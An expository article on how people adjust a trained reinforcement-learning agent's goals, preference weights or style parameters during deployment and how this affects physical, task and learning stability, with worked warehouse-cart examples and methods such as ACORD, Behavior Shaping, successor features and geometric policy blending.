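# Human adjustment of a learned agent's intent during deployment and its effect on stability

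## What a person can adjust in a trained agent, and what can become unstable

A learned agent is a program or robot that acquired its way of acting through training rather than from rules an engineer wrote by hand. Many learned agents have controls that let a person change what they pursue while they run. The operator of a warehouse cart can give it a new destination, tell it to prioritize smooth driving over speed, or move a slider that slows it down. Each of these changes the agent's intent, meaning whatever it currently pursues: a goal, a weighting of objectives, or a blend of several ways of acting. The current value of such a control is its setting. A new setting often does what the person wanted, but it can also make the agent fall over, swing back and forth or neglect its task. An agent that is still learning may also learn the wrong thing from it.

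Engineers have worked on a related problem since the 1960s in adaptive control, the design of controllers that retune themselves as conditions change. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, list high-performance aircraft among its early uses. The objective in adaptive control mostly stayed the same. Research on learned agents whose objectives change dates to at least 2005, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026). *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) proposed a single network meant to serve any preference a user might specify.

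### Policy, reward and return

Most such agents come out of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a cart: position, speed, load), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. A reward in general carries no information about long-term effects, as Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reinforcement learning for control*, so training aims at the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

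return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first is multiplied by about 0.35, and with γ = 0.99 by about 0.90. An agent with a low discount factor therefore gives little weight to distant rewards.

The agent and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. Open-loop control plays out a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens. The closed loop makes adjustment delicate because a new setting changes both the next action and the states the agent meets afterwards, and the agent may have had little practice in those states.

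### The controls, and what they are not

The simplest control is a goal input. The person specifies a destination or target position, and the policy takes it as an input and chooses actions to reach it.

Preference weights are less direct. They are numbers, usually summing to one, that set how much each objective counts. The agent earns a separate reward for each objective, and its overall score is the weighted sum of the returns. A conditioned policy takes the weights as an input alongside the state, so a person can change them at any moment. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed them halfway through a 1,000-step game of Tetris, from an even split between quick drops and combos to rotation alone. Without retraining, the agent began to rotate pieces much more often, after a short lag caused by its network's memory. This example is only weak evidence that the control is reliable, because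 they judged a single episode by eye.

Where a designer has trained several policies separately, the person can instead control a mixture weight, which is one policy's share of the combined behaviour. Suppose that in some state a fast policy would accelerate with probability 0.9 and a careful policy with probability 0.1. If the fast policy has a weight of 0.25, the blend accelerates with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. A fixed rule can also set the weight. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) combines a policy that maximises reward with one that follows alignment criteria, and its rule gives the second policy full control whenever an attack is affecting a machine that matters for those criteria. Because the weight is only ever 0 or 1, the agent switches between the two policies.

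Finally, a person can use a style parameter to request a level of some visible feature. In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) let people change how a robot moves with sliders from 0 to 1. Setting a speed slider to 0.8 requests a speed near the top of the range that the policy has learned, whereas a preference weight of 0.8 on speed fixes how much speed matters and leaves the actual speed to the policy.

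Adjusting an agent's intent is different from taking over its actions. In teleoperation, the person controls the agent directly and the policy is not used. In shared autonomy, the person still issues movement commands, and the machine infers a goal from them and helps reach it. Control can also pass back and forth during training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) learns when to let a robot act by itself and when to call in assistance, and it shifts control towards the robot's own policy as that policy improves.

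Moving the speed weight from 0.2 to 0.8 isn't retraining, because it changes an input to the network and leaves the parameters, the numbers inside the network, alone. Grading the cart's driving for a week does change the parameters, while steering it round a spilled pallet with a joystick changes one manoeuvre. People can teach a robot new habits through feedback, but Sheidlower and colleagues observe that this often takes long sessions, and that people who change their minds have to teach the robot again over several runs of the task.

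### A warehouse cart with two plans

How much behaviour should one expect from a given turn of the dial? A small example gives an answer that many people find odd. Suppose the cart has learned two ways of crossing the warehouse. The fast plan earns a total reward of 10 for speed and 2 for smoothness, and the careful plan earns 5 and 9. Write w for the weight on speed, which leaves 1 − w for smoothness. The scores are then

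fast plan: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

careful plan: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

and the cart follows whichever plan scores higher.

| Speed weight w | Fast plan | Careful plan | The cart drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 | carefully |
| 0.20 | 3.60 | 8.20 | carefully |
| 0.57 | 6.56 | 6.72 | carefully |
| 0.60 | 6.80 | 6.60 | fast |
| 0.80 | 8.40 | 5.80 | fast |
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | fast |

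The scores are equal when 2 + 8w = 9 − 4w, which gives w = 7/12, or about 0.58. Raising w from 0.57 to 0.60 therefore reverses the cart's behaviour, but raising it from 0.60 to 1.00, a change more than ten times as large, does not change it.

An engineer who monitors only the weighted score will not notice this. Both plans score about 6.67 at the flip point, so the score does not jump there, even though the reward for speed doubles from 5 to 10 and the reward for smoothness drops from 9 to 2. An operator who keeps adjusting the dial around 0.58 can make the cart alternate between the two plans, each of which is harmless when the cart sticks to it.

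A compromise plan could soften the jump, but only if its values are high enough. One worth (8, 6) would win for any w between 1/2 and 2/3 and give the operator a middle position. One worth (7, 5) would never win, because the careful plan beats it whenever w is below 2/3 and the fast plan beats it whenever w is above 1/2. Yet neither of those plans is better than (7, 5) on both counts, and an operator might well prefer it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues list this inability to reach every reasonable trade-off among the known limits of linear weights.

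A real agent's behaviour is messier than the cart's because its network only approximates the best plan for each weight. In the games that de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested, the return on some objectives levelled off past a certain weight, as it does for the cart. In Snake, however, the return on one objective fell as that objective's weight rose. This does not happen in the cart example, and the researchers suspect that the design of the reward caused it.

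### Three meanings of stability

Engineers, users and machine-learning researchers all want a stable agent, and they do not mean the same thing.

For a control engineer, stability concerns the physical state. Buşoniu and colleagues describe its core as containment, meaning that a system that starts within some bounded region stays within a bounded region for all future time. Asymptotic stability also requires the system to settle eventually at a fixed value or set. They stress that both properties are needed. For example, a cart can eventually settle on its line but first swerve two metres off it and hit the shelves.

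*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, defines a target state as asymptotically stable under a policy if the distance from it at step k stays below a bound that depends on the starting distance and shrinks as k grows. This guarantee holds only for starts within some radius of the target. When a person changes the setting, the target may move, and the agent's present state becomes the start of a new run. If the cart is going at full speed when someone asks for a crawl, that speed may be outside the radius around the new target, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

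Proofs of physical stability usually use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the policy runs. Such a function certifies one policy, so an adjustable agent needs one for each setting, or a single function that works for all of them, and a further argument that the agent remains stable when the setting changes.

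Can the agent's own objective serve as the certificate? Sometimes. Vernade and colleagues work through the classical case of linear dynamics with quadratic costs and no discounting, where the remaining cost under the best policy falls at every step by exactly the cost just paid. Discounting spoils this. If J(s) is the remaining cost from state s, c the cost of the next step and s′ the state that follows, then J(s) = c + γJ(s′), and rearranging gives

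J(s′) − J(s) = [(1 − γ)J(s) − c] / γ

The remaining cost falls only if c is larger than (1 − γ)J(s), which is easy to satisfy when γ is close to 1 but hard otherwise. Buşoniu and colleagues report the matching general result that discounting can lead to instability unless γ is close enough to 1, so an agent can be optimal by its own return and still drift away from where it should be.

A user cares more about whether the task still gets done, since a parked cart is physically stable but useless. Suppose the cart can also stay at the dock, which rates 0 for speed and 10 for smoothness. Staying then scores 10 − 10w, which beats the careful plan's 9 − 4w for every speed weight w below 1/6, so an operator who turns the dial far towards smoothness gets a cart that does not move. One remedy is to let the user weight only the other objectives while the reward for the task stays in force throughout,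 as *PCHC* (2026) does for humanoid robots.

Task stability also covers side effects. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether an adjustable humanoid responds strongly to a changed preference, whether the change disturbs other behaviours, and whether the robot still does its job without failing more often. Leakage is a change in behaviours that nobody asked to change. If the cart drives more smoothly on request but also starts to pass closer to the shelves, that is leakage, even though the cart delivers every load.

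*Stability-Guaranteed Reinforcement Learning for Contact-rich Manipulation* (2020) gives an intermediate definition, which requires every run to stay bounded and tend towards the task's goal position. This links the physical state to the task, but it applies only to tasks that consist of reaching a position and does not account for leakage.

Machine-learning researchers often use "stability" in another sense, to mean that the learning process converges rather than diverging or wandering. Buşoniu and colleagues warn against confusing this with the control engineer's notion of stability and call it "convergence" instead. For an agent in use, the definition should also include retention, since an agent gains little by mastering a new setting if it loses an old one. Training can unintentionally narrow the range of preferences an agent can follow. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight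 Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps. The training method then replaces every preference requested during that episode with the narrow trade-off the robot achieved, so the policy never trains on the others.

### Frozen agents and agents that go on learning

Learning stability matters during deployment only if the agent still learns there. A frozen agent has parameters that no longer change. Its response to a setting may be bad, but it is always the same response, and people can test it in advance. Put the dial back to 0.2, and in the same state the cart again has the careful policy it had before. (The state may of course differ by then, and a cart that has tipped over stays tipped.)

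If an agent keeps learning during deployment, returning the dial to an earlier setting may not restore the earlier behavior. For example, if the operator leaves the dial at 0.2 for a month, the cart gathers experience only of careful driving, and its response to 0.8 may change. Physical stability also becomes harder to guarantee, because an agent that learns online controls the machine with every intermediate policy, whereas offline learning uses stored data and never puts a half-trained policy in control. Buşoniu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that ensuring stable control at every step of online learning remained an open problem, especially in random environments.

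Adapting an agent after deployment can be worth the trouble. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) treats this approach as complementary to making robots robust beforehand by varying their training conditions. In one example, a general motion-tracking policy got worse under the errors of a particular teleoperation interface. Its designers trained a small correction and added it to the policy's output, which worked better than updating the policy directly. The example concerns interface errors, not a change of intent, but it suggests that an agent can adapt without overwriting what it already knew.

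### Where stability might come from

Most work on keeping an adjustable agent stable uses one or more of five approaches. The designer can train the agent for every setting in advance, so that nothing the person selects is new to it. The designer can keep the adjusted policy close to the base policy, which is the trained policy before any adjustment, so that the agent's behaviour stays near what people have already tested. The designer can also limit how often and how fast settings change, because switching between controllers that are each stable can still make the whole system unstable. An agent that keeps learning can treat the adjustments as evidence of what the person wants and improve its response to them. Or the designer can prevent the adjustments from distorting what the agent learns about its task. These approaches are mostly compatible. For example, the same cart could train on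 all speed weights, stay close to a tested policy, accept a new weight only every few seconds, and learn from some adjustments while ignoring others.

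## Training the agent for every setting in advance

On this view, an adjustment destabilises a policy because the policy was never trained on it. A neural network tends to behave well in situations like those it trained on and unpredictably elsewhere. The policy may never have trained on the new setting, or it may have trained on it only from the start of a run and never switched to it partway through. The remedy is to include both cases in training. If the warehouse cart has driven thousands of simulated routes at every speed weight, and the weight has often changed while the cart was moving, then the cart has already trained on the kind of change an operator makes by turning the dial. The approach is also practical because all the work happens before deployment, so the agent can stay frozen.

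### How a policy practises its settings

The usual tool is a conditioned policy, which takes the setting as an input. In the simplest version, the designer appends the setting to the list of numbers that describes the state. In *PCHC*'s more elaborate design, the preference weights modulate a group of sub-networks inside the policy. In either case, the training program draws a setting at random, feeds it to the policy, and computes the reward with the same setting. Hard acceleration from the same state then gets a high reward in one episode and a low one in the next, so the network can score well in both only if it uses the setting.

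How often the agent practises each setting depends on the distribution the settings are drawn from. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) trains four-legged robots on forward, sideways and turning velocities drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 (metres or radians per second) and held until the episode ends. Huang and colleagues drew the five style weights of their humanoid from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of numbers that sum to one, and they chose a version that favours lopsided sets. If the cart drew its two weights this way, the speed weight would fall below 0.1 or above 0.9 in about 41% of episodes, compared with 20% under a uniform draw. The cart would therefore often practise with settings that make it almost ignore one objective.

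Training can start with a narrow range of settings and widen it gradually. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot often developed unstable gaits when it trained on the full range of speeds across all terrains from the outset. Its designers instead began with speeds up to 0.5 m/s. They also reserved 20% of the sampled commands for maximum velocity in all three dimensions and 10% for standing still.

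An agent that keeps one setting for each whole training episode practises every setting without practising a switch between them. In one of their two simulators, Huang and colleagues changed the target speed every four to seven seconds of a ten-second episode but kept the style weights fixed. They leave changing preferences to future work.

### ACORD

Sheidlower and colleagues also include the changes in training. Their algorithm, Adjustable Control Of RL Dynamics (ACORD), trains a policy with one or more style parameters, each between 0 and 1. For a simulated two-legged walker, they used one parameter for forward speed and another for body angle.

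A request for 0.8 of the speed range makes sense only if the range is known, and before training nobody knows how slowly or quickly the walker can go without falling. ACORD learns the scale with a discriminator, a second network that receives the walker's current speed and guesses which setting is in force. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = average of (guess − setting)² + 1 / (highest guess − lowest guess + ε)

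Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the highest and lowest guesses come from a batch of stored experience. The first term penalises inaccurate guesses. Early in training, when speed and setting are still unrelated, this penalty is small even for an uninformative discriminator, because a constant guess of 0.5 has an average squared error of only 1/12. The second term penalises a narrow range of guesses. It equals 5 when guesses run from 0.4 to 0.6, and 1 when they run from 0 to 1. According to Sheidlower and colleagues, this term helps each parameter reach its full range sooner and makes the behaviour steadier.

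At every step the policy receives one of three rewards, and the algorithm checks the conditions in this order:

1. If the walker is in a failure state, the reward is the environment's penalty, which is −100 for a crash.
2. Otherwise, if the step makes no progress, the reward is a negative constant. Progress here means a positive forward velocity.
3. Otherwise, the reward is −log |guess − setting|, averaged over the style parameters.

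If the speed setting is 0.8, a speed the discriminator scores as 0.7 earns a style reward of −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and one it scores as 0.3 earns −log 0.5, or about 0.7. The walker can collect this reward only on steps where it is moving forwards and has not crashed, so standing still earns none at any slider position. Plain preference weights lack this restriction, which is why the cart stayed at its dock when its speed weight was low enough. Putting forward movement and not crashing before style gives the policy a strong incentive to avoid a crash but does not rule one out, and Sheidlower and colleagues accept that safety-critical uses may also need dedicated methods for safe learning.

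The practice in changing comes from resampling. Every n steps, ACORD draws all the style parameters afresh, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the walker carries on from wherever it is. The choice of n is awkward. The walker needs several steps to change speed, and if n is shorter than that, the setting has already moved on by the time the response arrives. The policy can then do no better than pick one speed and keep it. If the discriminator reads that speed as x, and the setting jumps about uniformly, the average reward per step is

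1 − x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

which is largest at x = 0.5, where it is about 1.69, and falls to 1 at either end. Such a policy would settle at a middling speed and ignore the slider. If n is as long as the episode, on the other hand, the policy never meets a change and cannot learn to respond to one promptly. Sheidlower and colleagues found that about half an episode worked in their tasks, and they expect the same of many others. That is a rule of thumb from trying it out. It also means that each training episode contains only about one change.

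After roughly two million training steps, the walker followed both parameters and could still vary its speed at different body angles. Over multiple runs with many settings, it avoided crashing about 94% of the time. A walker with a fixed setting would presumably also fall sometimes, so this figure alone does not show how many of the crashes were caused by adjustments.

Some later work reports lower fall rates. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a simulated humanoid following velocity commands fell in 21 of 1,024 half-minute runs, or 2.1%. Huang and colleagues measured fall rates of 0.25% to 0.34% in one simulator and 7.4% to 8.4% in another, depending on the training method. They warn against comparing the two sets of results because the simulators define a fall differently. They held the style weights fixed within each test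 run, so a low fall rate is evidence of stability at fixed settings, not during changes between them.

ACORD also works outside simulation. People later used it to adjust a painting robot, although the policy needed about three hours of fine-tuning after its training in simulation.

### Behavior Shaping in Overcooked

The same idea can produce an adjustable teammate. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained agents for a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, plate it and deliver it. Each delivery earns both chefs a reward of 1. Their algorithm, Behavior Shaping, adds three behavioural rewards for each chef:

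reward = team reward + ω₁ × (own delivery) + ω₂ × (onion in pot) + ω₃ × (dish plated)

At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws each chef's three weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy receives these weights as inputs, and they stay fixed for all 1,000 steps. One network plays both chefs, and training lasts for 500 million steps. After training, a person can set the weight for a behaviour to −1 to discourage it, 0 for neutral or 1 to encourage it. All three values are well within the range the agent trained on, since about a third of the draws for any weight are above 1 or below −1.

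Behavior Shaping adds its extra rewards to the task reward, whereas ACORD ranks them below it, so a negative weight in Behavior Shaping can cancel the task reward. At ω₁ = −1, a chef's own delivery earns it 1 − 1 = 0, while a delivery by its partner still earns it 1. If ω₃ is also −1, plating and delivering a dish gives the chef a total reward of −1. Leaving the deliveries to the partner is then sensible only if the chef can contribute in some other way. McDonald and Gonzalez did not assign participants in their user study the setting that discouraged both deliveries and onions, because it could produce degenerate behaviour.

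Random settings can also give the practice to the wrong agent. In the Forced Coordination layout, one chef does all the cooking, plating and delivering, and the other only hands over supplies. Varying the weights changes the cook's behaviour but adds no variety to the supplier's. The supplier also sometimes trains with a cook whose weights discourage using the supplies. McDonald and Gonzalez say this is why a Behavior Shaping partner with neutral settings did not outscore a partner from ordinary training in this layout, though it did in the other four.

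Training never changed an agent's settings within an episode. It did not need to, because participants chose the settings before each round and could not change them until the next. The same policy has not been tested with a slider that participants could move during a round, and it might behave differently.

### Stored policies and a bound on the loss

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical answer to how well one family of agents will do at a setting they never drew during training. An agent of this kind stores several policies, each trained for its own weights, and combines them when given new weights.

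The agent keeps a record of what each policy will collect, separately from what those things are worth. For every state s and action a, it learns the policy's successor features ψ(s, a), which are the discounted totals of each kind of reward that it will collect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. For the cart, these are two numbers, one for speed and one for smoothness. The value of the action under any weights w is then a weighted sum:

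Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

When the operator changes the weights, the agent can rescore its stored policies with a few multiplications and no further learning. In each state, it then scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score, a step that Barreto and colleagues named generalised policy improvement. They proved that the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy, less a penalty for estimation errors. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) builds on this guarantee.

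At equal weights, the cart's fast plan scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and its careful plan scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7. If the cart had to follow one plan for the whole route, it would choose the careful one. But the cart selects again in every state, so it can score higher than either plan would alone. Suppose the route is an open aisle followed by a tight corner, and the rewards for speed and smoothness are divided between them as follows.

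| Plan | Open aisle | Tight corner | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (6, 2) | (4, 0) | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Careful | (2, 4) | (3, 5) | 3 + 4 = 7 |

This example treats each stretch as one action and ignores discounting. At the start of the aisle, the agent also scores driving the aisle fast and then following the careful plan, which comes to 4 + 4 = 8. It takes that option and drives carefully at the corner. The example also assumes that the cart can still take the corner properly after driving the aisle fast.

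A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new weights. The loss is the difference between their returns, and it satisfies

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ × d + ε)

where γ is the discount factor, φ is the largest size that the vector of rewards can have in one step, d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest trained weights, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. An agent that has trained for nearly the same weights therefore cannot do much worse than the best.

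The bound tightens as the operator's setting gets closer to one the cart has trained for. Suppose that γ = 0.9, φ = 1, the estimates are exact, and the cart has trained only for pure speed (1, 0) and pure smoothness (0, 1). Equal weights lie 0.71 away from both, so the bound is 20 × 0.71, or about 14. This bound is useless because every policy has a return between −7.1 and 7.1 with these numbers, so no loss could exceed about 14 anyway. Training a third policy at (0.6, 0.4) reduces the distance to 0.14 and the bound to 2.8. With eleven policies, one at each tenth of the dial, the bound is at most 1.4 wherever the operator sets the dial.

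Barreto and colleagues propose covering the relevant weights in this way. To save memory, the agent can store a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those it already has. But the number of policies needed rises steeply with the number of objectives. For five objectives, a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 1,001 points. In practice, an agent may do well with far fewer policies than the bound requires. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach four of twelve targets, and its performance on the other eight improved too.

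The theorem is useful for adjustments in the middle of a run because it holds in every state, including the one the cart is in when the operator turns the dial. But ε must also cover every state, and a network's estimates are likely to be worst in states it has rarely visited. And the theorem compares the cart only with the best policy from its present state. If the cart is already moving too fast to miss a shelf, the best policy hits the shelf too, and the loss is zero.

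The bound assumes that the weights change but the dynamics do not. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends it to the case where both change, as when an operator asks for more speed on a wet floor. The new bound has one term for the distance between the old and new dynamics, and another for the error that arises because the stored predictions follow the new dynamics for only one step.

### Where practice runs out

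The most obvious difficulty is a setting outside the trained range. In *Contact-conditioned learning of multi-gait locomotion policies*, Ciebielski, Burgio and Khadiv (2024) trained a simulated two-legged robot to imitate a conventional controller, using only forward and backward movement. They then told it to walk at 0.5 m/s in directions ten degrees apart around a circle. A policy conditioned on velocity and gait could not follow the sideways commands. A policy conditioned on when and where the feet should next touch the ground followed them best, although it had learned from the same demonstrations. They attribute this to foot contacts capturing what different movements have in common, so the way a designer expresses a setting affects how well the policy handles commands outside its training.

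Some policies can handle settings far from those they were trained on. *AllGaits* (2024) describes a single policy for nine four-legged gaits that also managed gaits invented for the test, such as one with three legs in step and the fourth half a cycle behind. The robot in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* also followed commands beyond its training range. So a policy doesn't always fail outside its training range, but an engineer still has to try untrained settings to find out which are safe.

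Designers can limit the operator's control to the range used in training. If the cart has trained at speeds up to 2 m/s, the slider stops at 2 m/s. The operator loses any higher speeds the policy might have handled, but that loss is small compared with the risk of experimenting on a working machine.

Limits on the controls have to cover combinations of settings, because clipping each control separately can still allow two settings that work alone but are impossible together. Sheidlower and colleagues warn that their walker may misbehave if one parameter is set for forward movement and another for backward movement. Preference weights can't contradict each other in this way, since any set of weights defines a total to maximise, but the resulting behaviour may still be something nobody wanted. *ReLoco* (2026) limited combinations of commands in tests on a real humanoid. The robot could turn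 at up to 3 radians per second, but only at up to 1 when it was also moving forwards, and above a walking pace it received only straight-ahead commands. It spent about ten minutes outdoors under random commands without falling.

Clipping also does not limit how fast the operator changes the setting. An operator who drags the slider back and forth will send a new request before the walker has finished responding to the last one, and a walker trained with one change per episode has not practised this. Designers can train the agent on faster changes, as long as it has time to respond. Ciebielski and colleagues trained their biped on five settings in a row, each lasting one to three seconds, with walking and running mixed at random. All the policies matched the original controller at steady walking, but when the robot ran or switched gaits, the velocity-conditioned policy made larger errors and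 failed sooner than the contact-conditioned one.

The hardest problem for this approach is that the operator may change the setting while the agent is in a state it never encountered in training under the new setting. Suppose that every careful episode in training began with the cart at rest, and that careful driving never exceeds 1 m/s. The careful policy has never had to brake from 3 m/s, so it may handle the cart badly if the operator turns the dial from fast to careful at that speed. Clipping the dial to the range used in training does not prevent this, because the careful setting is already within that range.

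There is good evidence that the states an agent encounters in training matter more here than the act of switching. *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025) reports smooth changes between gaits on a real robot, although each training episode had contained only one gait. It attributes this partly to starting each episode with the legs and spine at random points in their cycles, so that the policy practised each gait from unusual positions. It adds that the policy controlled how fast each cycle ran, not where in the cycle a leg should be, so a new command could not make a leg's cycle jump. A designer can therefore prepare an agent for changes without changing the setting during a training episode, provided that the starting states resemble those that real changes will produce. Random speeds and positions might be enough for a cart, but such states are harder to invent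 for a humanoid in mid-stride, and resampling the setting during an episode generates them automatically.

Neither method can cover everything. Two sliders with eleven positions each have 121 combinations and 14,520 possible changes between them, and each change can come at any point in a stride. Random draws will leave the agent with little practice in some of those cases, and a low average failure rate can hide failures in them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for weak points in learned controllers for four-legged robots and found that even state-of-the-art ones could fail badly under small, well-chosen sequences of attacks. An engineer could run a similar search over sequences of settings, then add the sequences that caused failures to the training.

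A single policy trained for many gaits and skills can also perform worse than policies trained for specific tasks, as Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. For their robot, they trained five gaits under identical conditions and compared them on rough ground, stairs, high steps and stepping stones. They kept only trotting and bounding, which were the most reliable across terrains and complemented each other.

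## Keeping the adjusted policy close to the original

Training for every setting in advance works only if the designer can list the settings and can still train the agent. A company may buy a cart whose policy someone else trained, and its operators may want something that nobody listed. But the company does have a record of the cart crossing the warehouse thousands of times under that policy without hitting a shelf. Another approach to stability relies on that record by limiting how far a person's adjustments can move the policy from the base policy.

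Keeping the adjusted policy close to the original is attractive because nobody has to understand what was added. If a person expresses a preference badly, or a program infers the wrong one, the cart should still behave nearly as it did in testing, provided that the limit on the distance between the two policies holds. The cart also needs no retraining, because each time it acts it combines two finished policies, the base policy and an intent policy that favours the actions the person would like. The designer still has to decide how to combine them and how to measure the distance, and both choices matter a good deal.

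### Averaging two policies or multiplying them

The obvious combination is the weighted average from the earlier example of a fast and a careful policy. With a mixture weight of λ for the intent policy, each action a gets the probability

average(a) = (1 − λ) × base(a) + λ × intent(a)

The alternative is to multiply the two probabilities, each raised to a power, which gives the geometric blend:

blend(a) = base(a)^(1 − λ) × intent(a)^λ / Z

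Here Z is the sum of the products over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

The two methods differ most when one policy rules an action out. Suppose the cart reaches a junction and λ is 0.5.

| Action | Base policy | Intent policy | Average | Geometric blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Side aisle | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

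Averaging the two policies sends the cart down the ramp one time in four, although the base policy never goes there, perhaps because a loaded cart can't brake on it. The geometric blend gives zero probability to any action that either policy rules out, which leaves only the side aisle. In practice the protection is weaker, because a network that outputs probabilities rarely sets one to exactly zero. If each policy gave its ruled-out action a probability of one in a thousand, the blend would take the ramp about 4.5% of the time.

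The exponents on the two policies have to sum to one. Without exponents, multiplying two identical policies that choose an action with probability 0.9 would produce a policy that chooses it with probability 0.988, so the cart would change its behaviour even though the person wanted what it was already doing. *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2024) rejects the plain product for this reason.

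Averaging steering angles or speeds can produce an action that neither policy would take. Suppose a pallet blocks the aisle, and the base policy swerves 30 degrees left while the intent policy swerves 30 degrees right. The average is zero, so the cart drives straight into the pallet. Averaging the probabilities instead avoids this at any single decision, since the cart then picks either left or right. But a cart that picks again ten times a second will still zigzag towards the pallet.

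Multiplying does not help if both policies are Gaussian, meaning that each spreads its choices in a bell curve around one preferred action. The product is then another bell curve, centred between the original two. *PrefPoE* (2025), which uses such products to guide exploration during training, gives the formula for the new centre, which is the average of the original centres weighted by precision (one divided by the variance). Two equally precise policies that prefer opposite swerves therefore cancel out, and the cart again drives straight on.

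Weighting by precision can help when the policies conflict less sharply. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (2021) multiplies a learned policy by a known controller during deployment. If the learned policy's choices in some state are spread three times as widely as the controller's, the controller gets 90% of the weight, so the robot relies on the controller where the learned policy is uncertain.

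### A bound on the distance

The usual measure of distance between policies is the KL divergence. From the base policy to the blend, it is the average of log(base(a) / blend(a)) over the actions that the base policy takes. Substituting the formula for the geometric blend gives, for each action,

log(base / blend) = λ × log(base / intent) + log Z

and averaging both sides over the base policy's actions gives

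KL(base‖blend) = λ × KL(base‖intent) + log Z

The last term is never positive. A weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so each product in Z is at most (1 − λ) × base(a) + λ × intent(a). Those averages sum to one, so Z is at most one and log Z is at most zero. It follows that

KL(base‖blend) ≤ λ × KL(base‖intent)

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a more general version of this identity, which gives the distance to the blend from any policy.

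For example, suppose a base policy drives fast with probability 0.9 and carefully with probability 0.1, and an intent policy has these probabilities reversed. At λ = 0.5 both products are √0.09 = 0.3, so Z is 0.6 and the blend is (0.5, 0.5). Its divergence from the base policy is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5), or 0.368. The divergence between the two original policies is 1.758, so the bound is 0.5 × 1.758 = 0.879. Adding log Z = log 0.6 = −0.511 to the bound gives the exact value, 0.368. At λ = 0.25 the blend is (0.75, 0.25) and the divergence falls to 0.072.

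The average also satisfies this bound because the KL divergence is convex, so the bound is not a reason to prefer multiplying. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the same convexity to prove a similar result for mixtures of policies. In the example just given, the average is also (0.5, 0.5).

The average keeps at least a share 1 − λ of the probability that the base policy gives to each action, so its divergence from the base is at most −log(1 − λ), or 0.051 for λ = 0.05, whatever the intent policy does. The geometric blend has no such bound, because it drops any action that the intent policy rules out, and its divergence is infinite if the base policy sometimes takes that action. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models, recommends averaging to cover everything either policy does, and geometric blending to stay close to one policy while moving towards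 the other.

KL(base‖adjusted) is large when the adjusted policy drops something the base policy does, but small when it adds something new. If a cart's base policy never takes the ramp and its adjusted policy takes it 5% of the time, this divergence is only 0.051, while KL(adjusted‖base) is infinite. A designer who mainly fears new and untested actions should therefore limit KL(adjusted‖base).

### Dynamic Policy Fusion

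Palattuparambil and colleagues built a full system on the geometric blend. Their task policy comes from a network that estimates the future reward of each action. To infer the intent policy, they scored 2,000 runs recorded during that network's training on how well each matched a preference, such as keeping to the third lane. A second network, with memory, then learned to estimate the score from the steps of a run. Each action's value is the change it causes in this estimate, so a single score for a whole run becomes a value for every action. The agent doesn't have to drive again because the recordings already exist.

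A program scored every run in place of a person, counting without error how often the run satisfied the preference. Palattuparambil and colleagues acknowledge that real people tire and score inconsistently, and that their method did worse in early tests with fewer scored runs.

The system converts both sets of values into policies using a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value / T). A low temperature T puts nearly all the probability on the highest-valued action, and a high one makes the choice almost uniform. The system then takes the square root of the product of the two policies, which is the geometric blend at λ = 0.5.

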